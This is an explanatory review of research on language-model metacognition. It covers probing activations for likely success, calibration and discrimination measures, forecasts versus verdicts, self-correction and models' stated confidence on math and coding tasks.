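# Whether language models can judge which problems they can solve, and how that judgement affects self-correction

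## What it means for a model to judge difficulty and to correct itself

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models solve many problems in mathematics, programming and factual recall but fail on others, and their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their correct ones. Researchers are therefore interested in whether a model can judge which problems it can solve, spot a wrong answer after writing it, and correct the error. In people, psychologists call these abilities metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. According to *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), its uses include working out whether a problem is within reach and whether a solution is likely to be true.

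### One problem, ten attempts

Suppose a model receives the problem 4,837 × 6,294 ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, and gives the correct product, 30,444,078, six times. The answers vary because the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the software around it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The model's *success rate* on this problem is its probability of answering correctly under these settings. Six correct answers out of ten give an estimate of about 0.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.31 to 0.83. More attempts narrow the interval but cost money. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran their smaller models 50 times per problem but the larger GPT-OSS-20B only five times, so its estimated success rates come in steps of 0.2.

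*Model difficulty* is how hard a problem is for a particular model, and it rises as that model's success rate falls. *Human difficulty* is based on people's results. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated it from secondary-school students' results on about 4,000 competition problems, using item response theory, a statistical method that places questions on a scale from easy to hard according to who got them right. The two kinds of difficulty can differ. For example, a teenager with pencil and paper may reliably solve the multiplication above, even though a model fails it four times in ten.

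Difficulty also depends on what counts as success. Under *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, the model answers several times and the most frequent answer is selected. With a success rate of 0.6 and five independent attempts, the probability that at least three are correct is 0.68. If one correct answer among the five is enough, the probability is 0.99. Voting can also lower accuracy. At a success rate of 0.4, if all the wrong attempts give the same answer, the vote is correct only 32% of the time. *Output consistency* is how far a model's answers concentrate on one option. It differs from accuracy because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

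A model's success rate also depends on how much working it writes out. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. Developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length, often by rewarding correct final answers. Some have an effort setting. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and inspect), solved 86.6% of the mathematics problems in Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests at low effort and 92.0% at high effort, with voting over five attempts in both cases. A success rate, and any judgement about it, therefore applies to a model at particular settings.

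### Four questions that need separate answers

The claim that a model "knows" a problem is hard for it can mean at least four things:

1. Information about its likely success is present somewhere inside the model.
2. The model can report that information when asked.
3. The information changes what the model does, for instance whether it reasons longer, checks its work or declines to answer.
4. The change helps, so that more answers end up right or the same number cost less.

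A yes to one of these does not carry over to the next, and each calls for its own kind of experiment.

To test for presence, researchers look at *activations*, the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token it reads or writes. They fit a small classifier, called a *probe*, to those numbers. They run the model on many problems, store the activations from a chosen layer, label each problem solved or failed, and find weights w and an offset b such that σ(w·h + b) predicts the label, where h is the list of activations and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then test the probe on problems it has not seen. Because wordy questions might be harder, Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared their probes with predictors that used only a question's length or its vocabulary. If a probe beats such predictors, an outsider can extract the information from the activations,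 but the model itself may not use it.

Researchers test whether a model can report its own judgement of difficulty by asking it whether it can solve a problem. The model's answer, given in words, as a percentage or as a yes or no, is its *stated confidence*. This answer may not reflect all the relevant information inside the model. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found that probes on the internal activations of five open-weight models predicted success better than the confidence those models stated.

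In psychology, Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990) divided thinking into an object level, which does the remembering or solving, and a meta level, which holds a representation of how that work is going. *Monitoring* is the flow of information up to the meta level, and *control* is the flow of instructions back down. Control provides no information about the object level, so it needs monitoring to guide it. Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as data containing distortions, to be studied rather than taken at face value. That seems the right way to treat a model's stated confidence too.

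Control can follow monitoring and still give poor results. Their student volunteers sensibly spent longer studying the items they expected to find hard. But even when told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, they later recalled only 49% of the items.

The most direct evidence on control in language models comes from intervention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence trials from its average activations on high-confidence trials. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. So confidence drives behaviour in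 this model on this task. The experiment does not show whether the extra abstentions fell on questions the model would have got wrong, which is the fourth question.

Writers on language models use "metacognition" more loosely than psychologists do. Liu, Gani and colleagues note in *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) that the word is often used to mean only that a model reviews and rewrites its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three useful questions to ask of every finding, namely what the model monitors, how anyone can tell, and whether the result of that monitoring affects the model's later steps.

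### Ranking well and being overconfident

A set of confidence scores can be good or bad in two different ways. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank solved problems above failed ones. *Calibration* is whether the numbers match reality, so that answers given at 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. An invented model and five problems show how far the two can part:

| Problem | Stated confidence | Answer |
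|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | right |
| B | 95% | right |
| C | 90% | wrong |
| D | 85% | wrong |
| E | 82% | wrong |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. The two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in all six, so the AUROC is 1. If the model had got C right and B wrong, one pair would be out of order and the AUROC would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

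The model is also poorly calibrated. Its mean confidence is (98 + 95 + 90 + 85 + 82)/5 = 90%, but its accuracy is 2/5 = 40%, so it is overconfident by 50 percentage points. Many papers instead report *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. With bins ten points wide, the expected calibration error here is also 0.50.

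If a model gives 40% for all five problems, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the gap between them is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because ties count as half, and its scores are useless for picking out the errors.

The first model's fault is much easier to fix, because an engineer can use some graded answers to rescale its confidence. Rescaling that keeps the order does not change the AUROC, and no rescaling can create an order where there is none. Discrimination is most important for a *gate*, a rule that decides problem by problem whether to revise an answer. Here, the rule "revise below 93%" selects exactly C, D and E. But the threshold has to come from data. If the engineer took the confidence numbers at face value and chose "revise below 50%", no answers would be revised.

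AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*, so a stronger model may look more self-aware merely because it is stronger. They prefer a measure called meta-d′, which estimates how good at the task an ideal judge would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing this by how good the subject actually is gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks about sentences, and every ratio was below 1.

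The choice of problems also matters, because a decent judge of general difficulty will score well on a test that mixes trivial items with impossible ones, even with no information about the particular model. Moran and Whiting (2026) found this problem in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models, and the link between confidence and performance collapsed once they set aside the items on which all the models agreed.

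### Forecasts and verdicts

A model can judge its chances of solving a problem before it starts (a *forecast*) or judge its answer after it finishes (a *verdict*). For each problem, Kale had the model estimate its probability of success, attempt the problem, and then estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The verdicts were usually better than the forecasts, though mostly by a modest margin.

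Kale and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) both borrow the names "feeling of knowing" and "judgement of learning" for the two stages. These names can mislead readers from psychology, because Nelson and Narens use both terms for predictions about a later memory test. They call a judgement on an answer already given a confidence judgement.

In principle, verdicts should do better than forecasts. If a model's success rate is exactly 0.6 on each of a hundred problems, the best possible forecast is 60% every time. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because nothing known before an attempt distinguishes the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Verdicts don't have this limit, because the model can inspect its answer. For example, the product of 4,837 and 6,294 must end in 8, because 7 × 4 = 28, so an answer ending in 6 is wrong. A low AUROC for forecasts may therefore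 reflect random variation between attempts as much as a lack of self-knowledge, and a fair test compares forecasts with success rates over many attempts.

Reasoning models blur the distinction between predicting success before an attempt and judging an attempt already under way. Moran and Whiting found that such models, when asked whether they could solve a mathematics problem, often began solving it in their chain of thought and based their answers on that work. This may give a useful estimate, but it takes much of the computation needed to solve the problem, and it is poor evidence that the model had the information to make the prediction before it started.

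### What counts as self-correction

When a model revises its answers, the *correction rate* is the share of wrong answers it makes right, and the *corruption rate* is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Both rates depend heavily on the information the model has when it revises.

*Intrinsic self-correction* is revision by the model that gave the answer, without new outside evidence. The term comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used three prompts in turn to have a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. In the multiplication example, a model that noticed the impossible last digit and redid the calculation would be correcting itself intrinsically. If it ran the multiplication as computer code, it would have feedback from a tool. If someone with the answer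 key told it to try again, it would have feedback based on the correct answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research by the source of feedback, and also lists web search, proof-checking software and human comments as outside sources.

Correct-answer labels distort measurements of self-correction the most. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined, revision stopped as soon as the label showed that an answer was right, so it could not lower accuracy. With labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without them, it fell to 75.1% after one round of revision. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but this design would overstate any model's ability to correct itself, because the experimenter decides which answers need revision.

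Feedback from tools and tests has no such flaw, and it is worth running the code whenever possible. But experiments with such feedback test whether a model can use evidence of an error, not whether it can find the error itself. In intrinsic self-correction, a model can still have something to check its answer against. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking a proposed set is tedious rather than difficult, and a model can do it from the problem statement alone.

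Kamoi and colleagues point out that majority voting falls outside the definition of self-correction, because it selects among answers without refining any of them. It is still the obvious method to compare with self-correction, because the extra model calls used for a round of review and revision could instead generate more answers to vote on.

In reasoning models, it is also hard to tell where the first answer ends. These models often reach a candidate answer partway through the chain of thought, then test it or try another approach. This continuation is called *reflection*, and it happens before the user sees anything. The first visible answer may therefore already include a round or two of self-correction, leaving fewer errors for a second pass to fix. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why Gemini Pro, the strongest of their five models, gained less from revision than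 weaker ones did.

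## The signal of likely success inside the model before it answers

A language model computes activations for every token of a problem before it writes the first token of its answer. If those activations differ between the problems it will solve and the problems it will fail, a probe can detect the difference before the model answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a detailed experiment of this kind on mathematics and code. The following paragraphs go through it step by step, because the main doubts about the results each concern a particular step.

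### A probing experiment, step by step

The researchers first estimated each model's success rate on each problem from repeated attempts. They also made a yes-or-no label for whether a majority vote over five attempts was right.

Next the researchers recorded the activations in every layer at the few fixed tokens that follow the last word of each problem. These tokens are part of the chat template and mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Their activations vary from problem to problem because the network mixes in information from the preceding text.

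Then they fitted the probe. For success rates they used ridge regression, which looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ (sᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where sᵢ is the estimated success rate on problem i, hᵢ is the list of activations for that problem, and α sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty is needed because hᵢ contains thousands of numbers, while the main set of competition problems had only 640 for training. Without it, the regression could match every training label and still fail on new problems. For the yes-or-no labels they used logistic regression.

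The researchers tried every layer, several token positions and eight values of α, and kept the combination that did best on 160 further problems. They then tested that probe once on 2,975 new problems, because choosing the best layer on the test problems would have inflated the result. The score for success rates is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 when the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is unrelated to the right one.

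Finally, they built the text-only predictors for comparison. One used a word count. Another used word frequencies, with extra weight on words that are rare across problems (a method called TF-IDF), so it could learn, for example, that problems mentioning logarithms tend to be hard.

The 3,775 problems came from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), for which students' results give a human difficulty score. The researchers could therefore fit one probe to human difficulty and another to the model's own success rate on the same problems:

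| Rank correlation on unseen AMC problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

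### Human difficulty and the model's own

The probes' predictions correlated with human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87 and with the model's own success rate at only 0.40 to 0.64. This gap is weak evidence that the models represent what people find hard more clearly than what they themselves find hard, because word frequencies alone reach 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty. The probes beat word frequencies by 0.09 to 0.15 on human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 on the model's success rate. Differences between correlations are only a rough guide, but by this measure the activations add more information about the model's success than about human difficulty.

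The human scores are also less noisy, because they pool the results of many students, whereas GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of scoring five out of five, which ties it with problems that the model never fails. This noise lowers the correlation that even a perfect probe could reach. But it can't fully explain why the model's success rates are harder to predict than human difficulty, because the same was true of the Qwen models, which attempted each problem 50 times.

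Results for GPT-OSS-20B are better evidence that the two kinds of difficulty are distinct. The probe's predictions correlated with human difficulty at about 0.65 at low effort but only about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. So the activations contain information about likely failure that students' results don't.

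An earlier and broader study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), compared human difficulty and model difficulty less directly. It fitted probes to 60 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. The best correlation was 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC problems, 0.81 for human difficulty on programming contests, and 0.58 for difficulty scores based on language models' results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Larger models gave somewhat better probes for human difficulty, but size made little difference on GSM8K. However, the human and model scores cover different problems, and grade-school problems may vary less in difficulty, which would lower the correlation. The GSM8K scores also come from a public leaderboard of many models, so they measure how hard a problem is for language models in general, not for the model being probed.

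### Does the signal fade when the model reasons for longer?

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's success seems to become harder to predict as the model becomes more accurate. As reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, the probe's AUROC for the yes-or-no label fell from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.64, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. They conclude that extended reasoning makes the success signal harder for a linear probe to extract.

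But the two sets of numbers cover different problems. The accuracies are for MATH, a large collection of competition problems, whereas the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder contest. The separate results look quite different. The failure counts below are approximate and follow from the reported accuracies and test-set sizes:

| Test set | Failures, low effort | Failures, high effort | Probe AUROC, low | Probe AUROC, high |
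|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 670 | 400 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 132 | 74 | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 18 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 1,180 | 485 | 0.793 | 0.691 |

The signal did not weaken on MATH, the dataset the accuracies refer to. Much of the fall in the average AUROC comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at high effort and solved 28. Pairing each failure with each success gives 56 pairs, of which the probe ordered 21 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.375. Moving one failed problem from one end of the ranking to the other would change that AUROC by 0.5. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

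The same two failures explain why a non-linear probe seemed to recover the signal at high effort. The researchers tried a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can find patterns that a weighted sum misses. Its average AUROC at high effort was 0.76, against 0.64 for the linear probe, and they took this as a sign that the information was still there in a non-linear form. But all of the gain came from AIME, where the non-linear probe scored 0.858. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680). When the researchers used it to predict success rates on AMC at high effort, its correlation was 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. I see no good evidence here that non-linear probes recover a lost signal.

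The fall on AMC is less likely to be noise, since 485 failures are enough for a stable estimate. It may have happened because the probe had too few failures to train on at high effort. If the 640 training problems resembled the test problems, they would have included about 250 failures at low effort but only about 100 at high effort. MATH had 6,000 training problems, so its probe still had several hundred failures at high effort.

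Another possibility is that the remaining failures are harder to predict by any method. GPT-OSS-20B's effort setting is a line in the prompt, and the researchers record the activations before the model starts reasoning, so the settings differ mainly in which problems the model later fails. More reasoning may fix the predictable failures and leave careless mistakes that no method can predict. Consistent with this, the word-frequency baseline also got worse on AMC, falling from 0.692 to 0.625. In the success-rate results above, the probe's lead over word frequencies was about the same at high effort (0.15) as at low effort (0.16). Settling the question would require sampling many more answers per problem and training the probes on equal numbers of failures.

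*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related finding for a different outcome, whether a model would decide to intervene in a situation. Probes predicted this only modestly better than word frequencies did before the model reasoned, but much better than they did afterwards. For some decisions, much of the relevant information may not exist until the model has reasoned.

### How much can the text alone predict?

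A model's activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's fixed parameters, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model could in principle compute everything a probe uses. The activations may still make likely success easier to predict than the text does, but any measured advantage depends on how good the text-only predictor is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a predictor that always gives the most common label. It reports the probe's lead over the better of the two.

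Some impressive probe results look less so when compared with predictions from word frequencies. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but a predictor based on word frequencies reached 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-frequency predictor did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81.

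*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a linear probe on the small model Qwen3-4B, using 444 LiveCodeBench problems. The probe used activations from before the model answered to predict whether its first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Problems with longer prompts tend to be harder, so Di Cicco also subtracted from each activation the part that prompt length could predict. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, and length alone gave 0.657, which rules out length as the main explanation. Di Cicco was also careful to choose layers without using the test problems. But the paper has no word-frequency baseline, and on this benchmark word frequencies are a stronger alternative explanation than length.

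Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain where such shortcuts come from. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe that recognises only the subject will predict its errors fairly well. Question format can have the same effect, because a model that guesses will get about half of two-option questions right and almost no open-ended ones. Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtracting that from the probe's score. This correction is sensible but harsh, because when the question text and the model's internal state both predict failure, it attributes the overlap entirely to the text.

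Probes for human difficulty are especially prone to this problem. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems with difficulty ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.846 to 0.100 after they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token. The correlation fell less for the other two models, from 0.820 to 0.291 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.866 to 0.427 for the DeepSeek distillation.

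Stronger text-only predictors can outperform probes. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia questions. As a baseline, they used a separate OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained classifiers on those numbers. The best classifier, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 against 0.73 to 0.83. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes that also covered the first few dozen tokens of the answer beat predictors based on word frequencies, but had no clear lead over a language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

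### From trivia to mathematics

Text-only predictors do have a weakness, which is that they often fail on new kinds of question. Cencerrado and colleagues used this to test whether their probe had found anything more general. They kept the probe as simple as possible. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right and for questions it got wrong, giving μ₁ and μ₀, and took the difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ as the direction of success. The score for a new question is

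(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the activations lie on the side of the correctly answered questions.

This direction, trained on trivia, also worked on some other tasks without retraining. On questions about which country a city is in, it reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the embedding baseline that transferred best. On simple sums, it reached 0.78 to 0.86, while the baseline was near or below chance. So the direction had captured something that the question's wording did not supply. On GSM8K, however, it was almost useless, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

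They suggest that success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning may correspond to different directions in the activations. That may be right, but the models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 solved about 76% in experiments by Huang and colleagues. The models probably answered with little or no written working, which would make the test different from the usual GSM8K task.

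Despite this failure, probes can predict success in mathematics to some extent. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K itself, most reached AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.78. Probes trained on MATH also scored about 0.7 on GSM8K for most models, but only 0.515, close to chance, for the DeepSeek distillation. Transfer from GSM8K to MATH was less reliable. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.540 on MATH, compared with 0.850 for one trained on MATH.

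### Learning from every token of an answer

The probes described so far are trained on one set of activations per problem. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, instead train a small network F on the activations at every token of the answer. F(sₜ) estimates how good the finished answer will be, given the state sₜ after t tokens. Training moves the estimate at the last token towards the actual outcome, and each earlier estimate F(sₜ) towards the next one, F(sₜ₊₁). Over many answers, information about the outcome passes back to F(s₀), the estimate at the end of the prompt. This is *temporal-difference learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method. To judge a new problem, the researchers compute only F(s₀), so the model doesn't have to write anything.

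A problem counted as easy if the model solved it in all three attempts, and hard otherwise. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, the internal signal predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.94 on MMBench, a broad set of questions about images, but 0.67 on GSM8K. A baseline that measured the consistency of several sampled answers scored 0.66 on GSM8K, so the main advantage of the internal signal there was that it needed less computation. The MMBench score is difficult to interpret because the set mixes many kinds of question and there was no word-frequency or embedding baseline.

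### Is it this model's difficulty, or any model's?

Zhu and colleagues also applied an estimator trained on Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, and it performed at chance. Two networks can represent the same information with completely different numbers, so an estimator trained on one would fail on the other even if both contained the same estimate of difficulty. The result therefore doesn't show that the two models' estimates differ.

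A fairer test is to train a new probe on model B's activations to predict model A's successes and failures. If it predicts them as well as a probe on A's own activations, then A's activations hold no special information about A's results. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Masked by Consensus* on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and repeated it on one with 32 billion. Across the full set of questions, probes on a model's own activations were not reliably better at predicting its results than probes on another model's activations.

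The two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, which could have hidden an advantage for a model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which only one model was right. On factual questions, the model's own activations had a small advantage, typically 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers. It grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which would make sense if it reflected whether the model had retrieved a particular fact. On mathematics there was still no advantage. That is a strong negative result because the test favours a model's own activations, since any trace of model B's own success on these questions points to the wrong prediction for the other model.

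Lugoloobi and colleagues claim that models encode a "model-specific" notion of difficulty. Their probe beat human difficulty scores at predicting a model's failures, but a probe that had learned what language models in general find hard could do the same. Moran and Whiting's finding that stated confidence mostly tracks difficulty shared across models supports this explanation. On current evidence, the signal before a mathematics answer seems to be mainly about the problem, with little that is specific to the model. None of these studies ran the cross-model test on a reasoning model working at length, where the result could differ.

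These studies also don't cover the strongest models of 2026. Probing requires access to activations, which developers of closed models don't normally give to outsiders. The largest model in any of these experiments has 72 billion parameters.

### How training changes the probes

Reinforcement learning makes models better at mathematics, so it might also change what a probe can find. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. They saved a copy of the model after every step and fitted new probes to each copy. The model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%.

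Over the same period, probes for human difficulty on AMC problems stayed stable or improved. Probes for the GSM8K scores, which come from other language models, got up to 50% worse in the early and middle layers. Even with the overall trend across training removed, copies of the model with better human-difficulty probes tended to be more accurate, and copies with better GSM8K probes tended to be slightly less accurate. These results come from a single training run, and neighbouring copies are nearly identical, so the statistical tests probably overstate the amount of independent evidence.

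This also doesn't show that the model lost track of its own abilities, because the GSM8K scores stayed fixed while the model changed. A problem that was hard for the leaderboard models may have become easy for this one, and a good signal of its own success should then match the old scores less closely. To test whether the model lost track, an experiment would need to measure its success rates again at each step and fit the probe to those.

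The later study does include one comparison based on each model's own results. On MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues found a probe AUROC of 0.77 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, 0.84 for the version trained to follow instructions, and 0.74 for the version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training may therefore weaken the signal in some models, but it doesn't have to. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B, also a reasoning model, reached about 0.85 on the same problems.

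### Why a good probe does not show that the model uses the signal

A probe is trained on labels of success or failure that are not given to the model. To solve a problem, the model may need to represent the problem's topic, length and the kind of steps it requires. A probe can combine these features to predict failure well, even if no later part of the model combines them in this way.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. Lee and colleagues tried this with *attention heads*, the components that move information between token positions. They tested each head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by silencing the others and measuring how far its output pointed along the probe's difficulty direction. Four heads responded more to easy problems and four others to hard ones. When they reduced the easy-problem heads to a tenth of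 their strength and doubled the strength of the hard-problem heads, the probe's average difficulty estimate for problems rated 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8.

This part of the result is close to circular. Lee and colleagues chose the heads because their output moved the probe's estimate, so amplifying that output was bound to move it again. They therefore repeated the test with new problems and a separately trained probe. In Qwen, the intervention meant to make problems look easier lowered the estimate by 0.135, but treating random heads the same way lowered it by 0.370. In the DeepSeek distillation, the chosen heads lowered the estimate by 0.653 and random heads by only 0.073. But even in this model, when the aim was to make problems look harder, heads matched for activation size had a larger effect than the chosen ones.

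Lugoloobi and Russell also found that intervening on difficulty directions can change a model's accuracy and the length of its output, and Lee and colleagues found the same effect on length. But those directions came from human difficulty ratings, and there are many directions in which a large enough shift in a network's activations will change its output. None of these experiments shows that a model uses an estimate of its own success before it starts a mathematics problem.

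## What models say when asked whether they will succeed

Unlike probing, asking needs only a prompt, so researchers can put the question "will you solve this?" even to closed models.

### Two measures from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later papers still use, although the largest model it tested, with 52 billion parameters, is long obsolete.

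To measure *P(True)*, the researchers showed the model a question and an answer it had written earlier, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability it gave to (A). Without examples in the prompt, this probability was typically close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer tasks, the model's judgements also improved when the prompt included five of its own sampled answers, which showed how often its answers agreed.

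*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is a forecast of how often the model will answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, and if 20 were right, the target was 20/30. They then trained the model, with one extra output, to predict this fraction from the question alone. Neither measure is something the model says in conversation. The researchers also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but dropped this when early experiments showed no major gains.

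The AUROCs below are for P(IK) in the largest model:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, passage completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Passage completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Models trained to forecast their success on trivia could only partly do so on other tasks, where their forecasts were often poorly calibrated. The high score on arithmetic is probably the least impressive, because much of a sum's difficulty can be judged from the size of its numbers. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also responded to new information, which is a better sign. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article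 with the answer, even though training had used only questions without supporting text.

Later results on calibration are less encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text. Versions also trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated even in 2022, though a single rescaling largely corrected this. When researchers ask more recent models to state their confidence as a percentage, the figure is usually too high.

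### Forecasts on programming tasks

Programming suits this kind of experiment because automatic tests can check whether an attempt worked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task while preparing its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence fell steadily as the Claude models became more capable, but more capable GPT and Llama models were no better at forecasting.

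Newer models show the same fault on harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which a model must change several files of a real software project. A model making a forecast could read the project but not run or edit anything. A fresh copy of the model reviewed the finished change to give the verdict.

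| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean stated probability, verdict | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, forecast | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, verdict | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, verdict with instructions to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models were clearly very overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones. Forecasts had slightly higher AUROCs than verdicts in all three models, but this difference is much less certain and may be chance. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and from 0.46 to 0.70 for verdicts. Kale found that verdicts did better in smaller models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that forecasts may do better, even though a reviewer has more information, because a plausible-looking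 change makes the reviewer more confident.

Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's verdicts against known results cut their expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was still 0.58, so the rescaled verdicts would mostly be close to the 35% average and would be little help in deciding which changes to send to a human reviewer.

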